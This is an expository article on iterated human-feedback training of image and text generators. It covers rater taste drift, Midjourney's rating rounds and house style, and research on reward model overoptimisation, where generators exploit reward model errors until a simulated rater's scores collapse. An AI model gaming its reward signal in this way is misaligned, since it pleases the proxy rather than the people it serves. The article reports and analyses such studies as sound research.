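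Planes became common more slowly when raters' tastes drifted faster, moving 30% of the way toward what they saw in each round. The generator had started with an even mix of ten classes, and seeing that mix weakened the raters' preference for planes. Exposure began to strengthen that preference only once planes had become common. Drift favours whatever is already common, so it can work against a strong preference for something rare. None of the experiments began with indifferent raters and a lopsided generator, so they did not test whether drift alone can make one class dominate.

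The experiments also changed much more slowly than the equations predict. At the main sharpness setting of 5, one ideal large-K round would raise the share of planes from 10% to about 94%. A second type of image generator, retrained under that setting, reached only 58% to 59% after ten rounds, and three repeats gave similar results. According to the paper, this generator's pictures became blurry, which lowered the classifier's confidence in what they showed. At a sharpness of 1, the equations predict about 94% planes after five rounds, but the classes stayed close to balanced in the experiment. Real training evidently loses much of the selection pressure that the theory assumes, so the round counts in the lighthouse table don't indicate how many versions a real platform would need.

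A text experiment gave broadly similar results. In each round, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote 5,000 news items on world affairs, sport, business, or science and technology, and a simulated choice kept half of them. When the initial preference was for sport, sport made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round, and a preference for science and technology had a similar effect. But GPT-2 did not produce the four topics equally even when it trained only on an equal mix of real articles, so a developer can't assume that the output will match the mix in the reference collection.

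That matters for the paper's method of choosing reference data. The developer sets a minimum share for each kind of output that must survive and a cost for collecting examples of each kind. An algorithm then searches for the cheapest collection that guarantees those minimums even if raters never pick the protected kinds. In one image test, the aim was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each. The algorithm chose a training set with 33% reference data, nearly all of it pictures of those four classes, and after 20 rounds their shares were between 8.4% and 11.3%. Reference data split evenly across classes cost slightly less when it made up half of the training set, but left all four below 8%. At 80% of the training set, it kept all four above the minimum but cost about 50% more than the targeted collection.

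In the text test, the target was 15% for world news. The targeted collection reached 14%, at a higher cost than an even collection, which reached about 12%. The target in the calculation had already been raised to allow for GPT-2's poor fit.

### Whether people come to like what they see or tire of it

The case for drift depends on the assumption that exposure makes people like something more. *Co-Evolving Human Preferences* cites studies in which AI assistance changed the tone and vocabulary of people's writing and made their creative work more alike, and in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions. These studies suggest that people absorb something from the models they use, but they concern what people write and believe. Someone could pick up a chatbot's phrases without enjoying them, so the findings are weak evidence that people who see many glossy pictures come to prefer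 them.

People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, but repetition can also bore them. Which effect is stronger matters because they lead to different kinds of feedback. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish self-fulfilling feedback, in which a prediction brings about what it forecasts, from self-negating feedback, in which people's reactions prevent the forecast outcome. Raters' drift towards the generator's output is self-fulfilling. If they got bored instead, the feedback would be self-negating, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has predicted congestion there.

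The lighthouse example turns out differently if raters' weights move halfway towards the opposite of the current mix and everything else stays the same. The weight on a style with 55% of the output then moves towards 0.45. The glossy share falls to 53.8% after two rounds and 50.0% after five, and then stays within a percentage point of an even split. This kind of boredom preserves variety without any reference data. The paper's alternative rules for taste change don't cover this case, because tastes always move towards the output under them, either more slowly or with a weaker response to large differences.

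Real reactions could combine both effects. Raters might like a new look more for a few months and then tire of it, so the loop would first amplify the look and later suppress it. The timing would matter, because a rival style that had already vanished from the generator could not benefit when raters tired of the new look.

Frequent users may also react differently from everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues study models whose training sample and wider population both respond to predictions, and derive limits on how badly such a model can generalise. In the worst case they consider, the sample reinforces the model's predictions while the population contradicts them. On an image service, the most active raters might keep rewarding the house style while occasional users got bored and left, and the ratings would not reveal the problem. The paper's case study is about German job seekers, so this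 problem is possible on image services, but the paper does not show that it occurs there.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see either the house style or a varied set of pictures for several weeks, then ask both groups to choose between the same unfamiliar pairs of pictures. If the group that saw the house style chose it more often than the other group did, exposure would have increased its appeal, but if they chose it less often, boredom would be the better explanation. The experiment should test people more than once, since liking might rise before it falls.

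### Learning to like a style and learning to ask for it

Users can adapt to a generator by changing what they type, even if their tastes stay the same. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, studied this using prompts posted publicly in one of Midjourney's newcomer channels between January and March 2023. They kept 169,620 English prompts from 30,394 people and grouped them into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one person's attempts at the same image. The generator did not learn during a thread, so any adjustment came from the user.

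Users could request a larger version of a result they liked, and did so for a quarter of the prompts. Those prompts averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the rest. They also contained more of what the paper calls "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which are popular with users but add little content, and they were more predictable to a language model. The differences were reliable but small. A classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user had requested a larger version 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

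Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied how users changed their prompts in the 645 threads with at least ten prompts. Over the first ten attempts, prompts got longer and more predictable, and magic words made up a larger share of them. Prompts started out shorter in the threads where they grew than in the threads where they shrank, and both groups finished at similar lengths. Some of that pattern may be an artefact of sorting threads by whether their prompts grew or shrank, because an unusually short prompt is likely to be followed by a longer one. This sorting doesn't affect the rise in average length across all 645 threads.

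The paper offers two explanations and finds some support for both. Users may notice details they left out and add them, which would explain the longer and more complex prompts. They may also adopt wording that works well with the model, which would explain the magic words and repetition. The greater predictability is harder to interpret, since longer texts tend to be more predictable anyway. The study doesn't estimate how much each explanation contributes. Its long threads are only 0.6% of the total and come from unusually persistent users, although some analyses gave similar results with prompts for another generator, Stable Diffusion.

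None of this shows that users' tastes changed. A person who adds "highly detailed" may want the same lighthouse as before and have learned how to get it. Records of finished pictures can't distinguish a change in taste from a change in prompting, because the pictures would look more alike whether users had come to prefer detail or had all copied the same phrase.

The two changes also affect the rating loop differently. If tastes move towards the house style, people will choose it more often for any prompt, even just "a lighthouse". If only prompting changes, the new choices mostly affect the popular prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that training on these prompts and the pictures users enlarged could reinforce the model's existing preferences, because the prompts partly reflect what the model handles well rather than how people naturally describe what they want.

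An experimenter could separate prompting from taste by giving newcomers and experienced users the same picture to reproduce with a prompt. If the experienced users relied more on magic words, the difference would lie in how they prompt, since both groups would be aiming at the same image. Both groups could then choose between pictures without seeing or writing prompts, which would show whether their tastes also differed. The experimenter would still need to randomly assign people to weeks of practice, because people who already like the house style may be more likely to keep using the service.

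## Simulated rating rounds and the outputs nobody rated

Training with a reward model moves the generator away from the outputs raters compared, so the reward model increasingly scores outputs nobody has rated. In simulations, collecting fresh ratings and repeating the round corrects much of the resulting error. But the new ratings provide little or no information about styles the generator hardly ever produces.

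### Scoring pictures unlike the rated ones

Suppose people like warm light in a lighthouse picture up to a point. If w measures warmth, the true reward is 2w − w², which peaks at w = 1 and falls back to zero at w = 2. The first version's pictures all have a warmth between 0 and 0.5, a range in which warmer is always better. A linear reward model fits the ratings of these pictures well, with a slope of about 1.5. Training on that model pushes the generator towards ever warmer pictures. The model scores a picture with a warmth of 2 about 3 points above one with no warmth, although people like the two equally.

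More ratings of the first version's pictures would not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited ratings, the reward model that best fits one version's outputs is generally not the one that best fits a later version's. This assumes that the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly. If it could represent the right curve, enough ratings of the first version's pictures would locate the peak. In practice, extrapolation is risky both because reward models are imperfect and because ratings are limited.

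Rare styles get few ratings even in the version that people are rating now. If woodcuts make up 0.1% of a generator's lighthouses and the service shows 10,000 random pairs, about 20 pairs contain a woodcut. Even if raters prefer the woodcut 60% of the time on average, there is a 13% chance that woodcuts lose more of these 20 comparisons than they win. A typical estimate of their reward advantage would be 0.4, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1.3.

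If the next version makes woodcuts only 0.01% of the time, the expected number of pairs that include one falls to two, and there is a 14% chance of getting none. If woodcuts appeared only once in 100,000 attempts, the service would need a million pairs to get 20 comparisons that include one. A style the generator never produces gets no ratings, however much people would like it. The reward model may still score woodcuts sensibly if it has learned from similar pictures, such as etchings, but nobody can check this without showing raters some woodcuts.

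Ordinary rating rounds aren't designed to find such outputs. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls the usual sampling passive because the variety in the pairs comes only from the generator's randomness.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Language model developers have collected new ratings between updates for years. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the practice to Bai and colleagues (2022), whose reward model was unreliable on high-scoring outputs because it had too few ratings of them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, as another early example.

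Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for chatbots, to test how well the practice works. Their generator was a language model with 410 million parameters, and they used a model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The reward models trained on the larger model's choices had only 70 million or 160 million parameters, so they could only roughly approximate those choices, much as a real reward model approximates human choices.

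In each round, the generator wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater chose between them. A new reward model learned from the choices, and the generator then trained on that model's scores for 6,000 steps. The experiment ran for four rounds, with eight repeats of most set-ups. The KL penalty was very weak, so the generator could move far from its starting point. Because the rater was a program, Wolf and colleagues could have it score the generator's answers throughout training. They could then detect overoptimisation when the reward model's score stayed high while the rater's score fell.

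In the first round, the rater's score collapsed when the generator's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. The original generator would practically never have written a typical answer at that distance, so the rated answers included nothing like it. By the fourth round, the rater's score stayed positive at similar distances, however the reward model combined old and new ratings. The gap between the rater's score and the reward model's score narrowed from round to round.

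Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. By then, the reward model's scores were closer to the rater's, so there was less error left to correct. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every set-up. In each round, the reward model was most accurate near the outputs the rater had just compared, and its scores diverged from the rater's again as the generator's outputs became less like those.

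Further rounds may not converge on a reward model that is stable in the performative-prediction sense. Wolf and colleagues point out that the standard convergence theorem generally doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the generator. Their results show improvement over four rounds, but it isn't guaranteed to continue in later ones.

### Keeping old ratings

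Developers also have to decide what to do with the ratings from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping all of them, especially when the generator had moved a moderate distance. But by the fourth round, this meant training the reward model on 4,000 comparisons, instead of the 1,000 available from the newest ratings alone.

Other runs help separate the effect of the ratings' age from that of their number. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons worked much better than the first round, which also used 1,000, so fresh ratings help even when their number stays the same. A sample from all rounds, the size of a single round, did slightly better than the newest ratings alone but worse than the full collection, so much of the advantage of keeping all the ratings seems to come from having more data. Combining the successive reward models, for example by averaging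 their scores, did not match the full collection when the models had 70 million parameters, but some combinations came close with 160 million.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that a language model performed better when its reward model learned from both old and new comparisons than when it learned from either alone. The paper suggests that the older data help the reward model retain what it had learned, while the newer data add information about improved answers.

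Old ratings could also preserve information about rare styles. Suppose that woodcuts appear in 20 of the first round's 10,000 pairs and that their share then falls tenfold in each round. After four rounds, a service that kept all its ratings would have about 22 comparisons involving woodcuts, while one that used only the newest ratings would almost certainly have none. But those 22 would be a tiny part of the 40,000 comparisons collected, and Wolf and colleagues did not test whether a reward model can learn a rare style from so few examples.

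Reward models trained on human ratings also become less accurate on newer data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats. A reward model trained on annotators' ratings up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. In a separate task, where annotators chatted with the characters live, accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding a later batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to between 72% and 74% in the first task, and accuracy on earlier batches stayed about the same.

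These figures make it hard to dismiss the problem as an artefact of simulation, but they don't show how much of the drop came from the generator, because the conversations and the product changed too.

Fresh ratings did not prevent overoptimisation at Meta either. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time according to one trained on internal conversations. In a test with users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues treated the disagreement between the reward models as a warning sign and then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

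### Restarting or continuing

A developer can train each new version from the original generator or from the latest one. Wolf and colleagues compared these options using the fixed-size sample of ratings from all rounds. The generator that restarted from the original each time improved in every round. The one that continued from the latest version overoptimised in each of the first two rounds, and its average score from the rater did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

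The generator failed to recover even though the later reward models had learned from ratings of its bad answers. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning that the generator had become nearly certain what to write. Training can only reinforce outputs that the generator produces. If an image generator overexposes nearly every lighthouse, an improved reward model may correctly score overexposure low, but the generator will seldom make a well-exposed picture for training to reinforce.

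A compromise was to start each round from parameters partway between the previous round's start and its end. The average score then rose from round to round, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting was the most reliable option, although it discards the previous round's training and so may limit how much the generator can eventually improve.

Restarting should also help with variety, because each round begins with the original generator's mix of styles. But the next outputs to be rated still come from the version that training has narrowed, so woodcuts would remain almost unrated. A developer who wanted to keep woodcuts would have reason both to restart the generator and to keep the old ratings. This is an inference from how the loop works, since Wolf and colleagues reported no measure of output variety.

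### When retraining does not correct the errors

Gauthier and colleagues are less optimistic about fresh ratings. They point out that an output earns a score now and, once someone has rated it, also changes the next reward model. Ordinary training optimizes only the score, so the generator exploits the reward model's errors regardless of how the resulting ratings will affect the next reward model. Under some conditions, those ratings can reinforce the errors.

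The warmth example shows one way retraining can go wrong. Once the generator makes pictures with a warmth of about 2, a straight line fitted only to the ratings of those pictures slopes downwards. The reward model then always scores cooler light higher, so the generator overshoots the ideal in the opposite direction. A reward model that could fit a curve would not have this problem.

In Gauthier and colleagues' main simulation, each output was a list of ten numbers, and the true reward had a single sharp peak. A small reward model learned from the 50 most recent outputs. The generator first approached the peak and then drifted away. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. A larger reward model could greatly improve the result of ordinary training.

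These findings are compatible with those of Wolf and colleagues, who also got better results from larger reward models and trained each new one on at least 1,000 comparisons. Fresh ratings seem most likely to help when the reward model is large enough to learn from them and has enough data that it doesn't depend on the latest few outputs.

Gauthier and colleagues propose lowering the scores of outputs that the reward model currently overrates. They tested this on a language model with one billion parameters, using simulated ratings and another language model as judge. When the correction used the simulated rater's actual preferences, the resulting answers won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But a real developer wouldn't have that information for every candidate. A practical version, which estimated the error from changes between successive reward models, won 242 comparisons and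 lost 201, with 374 ties. The experiment also updated only the last layer of the reward model, which may have favoured conditions where ordinary retraining does badly.

### Reweighting ratings already collected

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without any new ratings. They retrain it on the original comparisons, but give more weight to pairs that the current generator would be more likely to produce. For a pair of outputs A and B, the weight is

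w = (new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B)

Suppose the first version made golden and blue lighthouses equally often, and the current version makes 80% golden and 20% blue. A pair of golden pictures then gets a weight of 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, a mixed pair gets 0.64, and a pair of blue pictures gets 0.16. With enough data, the weighted comparisons give the same average error as fresh ratings of the current version's pairs would. If the reward model can't fit every comparison, the weighting therefore pushes it to fit the kinds of pictures the current version makes most often.

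The formula leaves out the chance that people prefer A to B, because that chance appears in both the new and the old probability of a rated pair and cancels. This works only if tastes have stayed the same, because reweighting raters' old choices can't show whether they have since grown tired of golden light.

In the main experiment, a language model with one billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and a larger reward model rated the summaries. Averaged over three runs, the reward model rated the generator's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training, and 73.6% after training that included two reweightings. On chatbot instructions, a different generator improved less, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

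Reweighting accounts for only part of this gain. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest version of the generator instead of the original, which lets the generator move further in total. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6%, moving the penalty's reference point raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point alone produced about two thirds of the improvement.

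The language experiments also tested only a very mild correction, because their weights were much closer to equal than the formula implies. Exact weights can be so uneven that a few pairs dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues compressed them. With their settings, no pair's weight could rise more than 0.5% above 1, and a pair that had become a million times less likely lost only about 1% of its weight.

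Even exact weights could not recover a style that nobody had rated. The method requires the old generator to have had some chance of producing everything the new one can. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every possible text a probability above zero. But if a style appears in none of the pairs in a finite collection, there are no ratings of it to reweight.

A style with a few ratings is only slightly better off. If woodcuts grew from 0.1% of the output to 10%, each of the 20 original comparisons would get a weight of about 90, so together they would count as much as 1,800 ordinary comparisons without containing any more information. If woodcuts had lost 11 of the 20 by chance, reweighting would magnify the mistake.

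### More accurate scores, less varied outputs

Even if fresh ratings made the reward model perfectly accurate, training would still make the best-liked outputs more common and the rest rarer. More accurate scores may even narrow the range of outputs further, because a developer can train for longer before quality starts to fall.

*DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes the loss of variety in image generators partly to reward models scoring each picture separately. A hundred nearly identical lighthouses can all get the top score. Raters who see only two pictures at a time have no good way to object to the repetition either. They may want more variety across the hundred and still choose the golden picture in every pair.

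Fresh ratings also become less informative about a trait as it spreads. When half of the pictures have golden light, about half of random pairs include one picture with it and one without. When 99.9% have it, only about 20 in 10,000 pairs are mixed in this way. If every picture has it, no pair shows whether people like it, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two pictures' scores. The reward model can still predict choices in these pairs well by judging composition or detail, so high accuracy on the latest ratings doesn't show that people like what all the pictures share.

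Ackermann and colleagues measured variety in their chatbot experiment by generating 20 answers to each of 256 prompts and counting the groups of answers that shared a meaning. The average was 11.9 groups per prompt after ordinary training and 11.3 with two reweightings, although the rater preferred the reweighted generator's answers more often. The drop is small, and either the reweighted scores or the change in the KL penalty could explain it equally well.

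Some loss of variety in image generators comes from faulty scores. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on reward models often leads to a single style or widespread overexposure, which it attributes to the reward models' biases. New ratings could correct a bias toward overexposure as long as the generator still makes enough well-exposed pictures for comparison.

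The training method also affects how varied the pictures are. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO, a widely used training algorithm, with LOOP, which scores each picture relative to others made from the same prompt. PPO gave the least varied pictures for every prompt tested. With LOOP, making more pictures per prompt during training raised both the reward and the variety, so a higher reward doesn't always mean less variety. The paper measured variety as the average distance between pairs of pictures, which can miss the loss of entire kinds of picture.

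These image experiments used a reward model for training, without repeated rounds of new ratings. They support the individual steps of the argument but do not show how an image generator's variety changes when people rate each new version.

### A rater whose tastes cannot change

The simulated rater in Wolf and colleagues' experiments never changed, so it would have made the same choice between two answers in the fourth round as in the first, however many similar answers it had judged in between. Ackermann and colleagues also used a fixed reward model to rate summaries. These simulations can show whether a reward model comes to match fixed preferences, but not whether raters grow fonder of a house style or tire of it as they see more of it.

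A simulated rater can also be wrong about unusual outputs. The 7-billion-parameter model was itself a reward model, and its scores are least trustworthy for answers unlike its training data. The experiments rely on those scores even when the generator has moved very far from its starting point. Human raters might dislike some answers that the simulated rater scored highly, in which case the experiments would underestimate overoptimisation.

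Nie and colleagues used real annotators, whose tastes could have changed. Their later reward models predicted old and new batches about equally well, which suggests that the annotators had not started reversing their choices on similar conversations. But the annotators were trained and followed nearly constant guidelines, so their consistency is weak evidence about how ordinary users' tastes develop.

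## Image platforms and their house styles

Midjourney, a subscription image service, announces its rating rounds and explains what some of them are for, so outsiders can partly reconstruct its feedback loop. The announcements show that ratings feed into new versions, but also that the company chooses what raters see and what the default look should be. They don't show whether the pictures have become less varied. Tests of other companies' models provide clearer evidence that reward models can favour polished and cheerful pictures even when those pictures don't match the prompt.

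### What Midjourney's raters see

Midjourney held four rounds of ratings before it opened V8 to users in 2026. In each round, people saw two images made from random community prompts and picked the one they found more beautiful, or skipped the pair. The rounds differed mainly in which images were shown.

For the first round, announced in *V8 Rating Party!*, Midjourney used images it described as plain, boring and even bad. It called labelling this "junk" a very important part of its process. The second round, *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, lasted one day and used only prompts that asked for text in the image, so that the company could tune V8's typography. In its *V8 Rating Party* post for the third round, Midjourney said the previous round had been more about learning what is bad, and that it now wanted to learn what is good. That wording is almost unchanged from a V7 announcement, so it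 may not describe V8's rounds exactly. The final *V8 Rating Party*, which Midjourney planned to run until release, paired images in strongly different styles to calibrate personalization, the feature that adapts the generator to each user's taste.

The V7 rounds had followed much the same order. Midjourney's *V7 Rating Party!* began with plain or bad images, the second *V7 Rating Party* focused on what is good, and the third *V7 Rating Party* used pairs of very different images for personalization. Rating rounds go back at least to V5. In March 2023, two days before that version came out, the user Buntworthy (2023) shared some favourite pictures from a V5 rating party.

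In all four V8 rating rounds, Midjourney told raters that the images were not representative of the coming model. These rounds therefore only partly fit the usual description of a rating loop, in which people rate what the current version makes. Midjourney also remarked that images are always embarrassing in a first round, which suggests that an early, unfinished V8 made them. Older ratings could already have shaped that model, so the images may still have been products of the loop. The announcements don't specify which generator made the images or how the company uses people's choices in training.

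Rating bad pictures extends coverage to the bottom of the scale. It does little for a rare style, such as that of the woodcut lighthouse, unless some of the bad pictures are woodcuts.

Once people could use V8, the ratings came closer to the usual description. In *V8 Alpha*, Midjourney asked users to open their own V8 images and mark whether they liked each one. Those ratings are on-policy and come from the people who wrote the prompts. Later, to prepare major aesthetic updates for V8.1 and V8.2, the company asked in *High-res rating* for comparisons of "raw" images at full 2K resolution, which it had never used in a rating party. It wrote in *V8.1 Updates* that the ratings were still helping it improve V8.2, and it thanked raters again when it launched *Version 8.2*.

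Midjourney has also had users rank images from every version of its model. In *Rank images from all time!*, shortly before V7 became the default, the company acknowledged that many people were still enchanted by earlier models, perhaps by the colours of V3 or the textures of V5. It hoped to use the rankings to bring more "old MJ magic" into new models or to build new style modes.

This shows raters pictures that the current generator might rarely make, so it fills a gap in the ratings. It protects old styles less than reference data would, because old styles still have to win comparisons. If V3's colours lost most of their comparisons, the ratings would give Midjourney no reason to bring them back. The request is weak evidence that the output had narrowed, because people can miss an old look even if the new version makes just as many kinds of picture.

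### How the default look has changed

When Midjourney began testing V5 in March 2023, it promised more diverse outputs and a wider stylistic range. Seven weeks later it released V5.1, which it described as "more opinionated (like V4)" and much easier to use with short prompts (Willison, 2023, *Midjourney 5.1*).

Willison gave both versions the prompt "pelicans having a tea party". V5 made photorealistic pelicans that stood near a tea service in a natural setting and mostly ignored it. V5.1 put them in a formal tea room, in a more whimsical and illustrative style, and gave some of them little hands to hold the tea. He thought V5.1 handled the prompt better, though he admitted the prompt was vague and silly.

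A short prompt leaves most of the picture open, and an opinionated generator fills the gaps with its own style. If it fills them in much the same way every time, variety falls. The step from V5 to V5.1 is therefore a plausible case of narrowing, and if so, the company did it on purpose and advertised the result. Willison's comparison can't settle this because it used a single prompt, which shows that the look changed but reveals little about the range of pictures each version could make.

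According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, Midjourney explained that before it introduced personalization, its algorithms filled the gaps in a prompt with their own "preferences", which generally reflected the combined preferences and biases of its community. Midjourney thus came close to admitting that its house style comes from its users' collective taste. With personalization, the generator fills more of the gaps according to the individual user's taste. The feature at first required at least 200 ratings or likes, and users can set its strength from 0 to 1,000.

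Midjourney's V7, released in April 2025, was the first version with personalization on by default, according to Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model*. Since then, two people who type "a lighthouse at dusk" may get different kinds of picture. Each user might see less variety than before while the platform as a whole produces more, so a measurement of variety in V7 would have to specify whose pictures it covers.

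When Midjourney opened the V8 alpha, it told users that it was still working on the default aesthetics and recommended a "raw" setting to anyone who wanted a plainer look. About a month later it released *V8.1 Alpha*, which it described as having a consistent and familiar aesthetic in the spirit of V7. In *Midjourney V8 Prompting*, Crosley (2026) also judged that the look had moved away from V8.0's "hyper-polished" style and back towards V7's. Community notes by Prompt FAQs (2026) described the change as favouring aesthetics, with images following the prompt slightly less closely. When V8.1 became the default, Midjourney again said that its aesthetics were consistent with V7's.

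V8.2 followed on 24 July 2026, according to VidMuse's *Midjourney 8.2*, and this time Midjourney advertised bolder, edgier and fresher images. Prompt FAQs' *V8.1 Community Release Notes* (2026) said that the same prompts would work in both versions, which differed mainly in aesthetics.

If raters' tastes stay the same and nobody intervenes, repeated selection should move a generator's look steadily in one direction. Midjourney's look has reversed at least twice, when V5.1 went back towards V4 and when V8.1 went back towards V7. The move back towards V7 also had a practical use, because subscribers had saved style references and moodboards (collections of images that set a style), and Midjourney promised that these would now be very stable. So the record fits deliberate choices by the company better than unnoticed drift.

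Those choices don't rule out narrowing. V8.1's images could look just like V7's and still include fewer kinds of lighthouse, and a company would be unlikely to mention that in an announcement promoting a release. A bolder look in V8.2 doesn't imply more variety either, because every picture could be bold in the same way.

Settings also affect how much of the house style a user gets. Besides the raw setting and the strength of personalization, users can adjust a parameter called chaos, which adds surprising elements. Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026) lists more tools that appeared on Midjourney's test site in September 2026, including live previews of a user's prompt in different styles. Users who explore these options may see more variety than any earlier version offered, but they see only the default if they type a few words and accept the result.

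### One rater's 5,445 choices

Some time before Midjourney released V7, the pseudonymous writer gwern rated 5,445 pairs of its images in about a week to find out what personalization could do. He found that it helped counter what he called the "Midjourney look", an excess of colour and a single centred figure, often a sexualised woman. But he felt that ratings after about the first 400 added very little, partly because the pairs were so uninformative.

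Most of the images he judged struck him as extremely similar, with endless interiors, food and glossy marketing pictures. He blamed the raters, himself included, as well as the models. He had to force himself not to choose the glossy, well-made but unoriginal picture, particularly after a long run of ratings. He thought the experience had left him even more allergic to "AI slop".

Boredom may not correct the loop. Although gwern grew more tired of the glossy look, fatigue made it harder for him to vote against it. If many raters react the same way, their choices could keep rewarding a style they like less and less.

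Gwern also objected to the training goal, because a generator can win more than half of random comparisons by being reliably pleasant. He would rather have one whose best picture out of a hundred beats every rival, even if many of the other 99 are failures, and that goal leaves room for unusual pictures.

His account is one informed person's testimony, and he was already looking for this problem. Some of the sameness he saw came from the prompts, which other people had written. Another user, who had ranked about 2,000 images and found most of them poor, replied that personalization had still captured some of his key tastes, including a sense of narrative detail quite unlike the usual Midjourney picture.

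### The same motifs for unrelated prompts

Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, documented a different kind of sameness on Midjourney. They use "default image" to mean one that recurs across unrelated prompts, usually because the generator doesn't recognise the words. They tested version 6.1 with 130 such prompts, among them invented names, misspelt words and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Ten default images recurred in the 520 results, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

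Midjourney's stylisation setting was set to zero for this test, so these motifs don't depend on it. But the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, was also fixed. With other seeds, the same prompt led to different default images that shared only some motifs.

To see whether this happens in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected 757,728 images that users had made with Midjourney versions 1 to 6.1 from prompts of at most 25 characters. They grouped images with very similar embeddings and kept only groups whose prompts had little in common. This left 4,715 groups, which contained just under 5% of the images. Many groups showed familiar Midjourney subjects, such as a town on a floating island or a person walking up an endless staircase. The researchers warn that the percentage depends on their filters and doesn't describe the platform as a whole.

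The motifs changed from version to version, though versions 3 and 4 shared some of them. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 produced very similar default images for the same prompt, and 5.1 and 5.2 used related motifs in a more surreal style. The paper attributes the overlap between versions 3 and 4 to shared training data, which would carry a motif from one version to the next without any ratings. It also predicts that default images will become rarer as generators learn more words, but gives no figures by version to test this.

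Ratings might discourage default images or reinforce them, depending on what raters are asked. When Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people a default image together with the unrecognised prompt behind it, their satisfaction averaged 2.4 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for an image that matched its prompt. Midjourney's raters choose the more beautiful picture, and gwern admitted to ignoring the prompts altogether. He thought that prompts as empty as "5" or "art" gave much more interesting pictures than nearly all of those he had to rate. An attractive picture that has nothing to do with its prompt could therefore do well in a rating party.

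Default images are similar pictures that come from different prompts, and Simonen and colleagues did not measure narrowing. Their collection has four pictures for every prompt, so one could calculate how much the four differ in each version. The comparison would be rough, because people wrote different prompts in 2022 and 2025, and removing exact duplicates may have left few prompts that appear under several versions. The study excluded V7 because of personalization, so later versions would need separate treatment.

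None of these sources measures the variety of one platform's images across its versions. The closest is Albuquerque and colleagues' comparison of older and newer generators. A proper test on Midjourney would give the same few hundred prompts to every available version, with personalization off and the other settings equal, and generate many images for each prompt. Outsiders could run this test, but only while the versions remain available. Midjourney announced that it would retire V8.0 two weeks after V8.1 became the default.

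### Rated pictures that trained other generators

People's ratings and Midjourney's pictures have reached other generators through open datasets. For the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset, people rated images made by early text-to-image models. LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, used those ratings and ratings of photographs to train a scorer. It then used the scorer to select attractive pictures from its huge collection of web images. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an influential open generator from 2022, lists the resulting LAION-Aesthetics data among its training material.

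JourneyDB is a dataset of pictures that Midjourney users had chosen to enlarge, so it is a real example of the curation that Ferbach and colleagues model. PixArt-α, an open generator from 2023, was trained on JourneyDB in a late stage meant to make its pictures more attractive.

Both chains are open, because the new generator's pictures did not go back to the people who had supplied the ratings, and so the selection did not compound. LAION-Aesthetics consists mainly of ordinary web pictures, so it passes on the raters' taste, while JourneyDB also passes on Midjourney's own look. Either dataset could make generators from different companies resemble each other without making any of them less varied than its predecessor.

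### Low scores for gloom, blur and ordinary faces

Many developers now use a shared reward model to pass aesthetic preferences to their generators, and some popular reward models are strongly biased. In *Position* (2025), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Guo, Qian and colleagues tested what happens when someone deliberately asks for an unattractive picture. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to request qualities that raters normally mark down, such as poor lighting or broken shapes. Ten generators made one picture from each original prompt and one from each rewritten prompt. The researchers then used reward models to choose which picture in each pair better fitted the rewritten prompt.

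A large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with people's, supplied the right answers. HPSv3 picked the right picture 38% of the time and HPSv2.1 57%, but PickScore did so 85% of the time. The unusual picture was the right answer in most pairs, so these figures largely reflect how often each model chose it. CLIP and BLIP, which match text to images and were not trained on preferences, scored 91% and 97%. Small models could therefore do the task well, and Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training caused the failures.

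They found the same pattern with emotions. They edited pictures of happy people to look angry, afraid or sad, then tested which picture each model matched to a prompt naming the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the angry picture 19% of the time, the fearful one 32% and the sad one 44%. BLIP chose them 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

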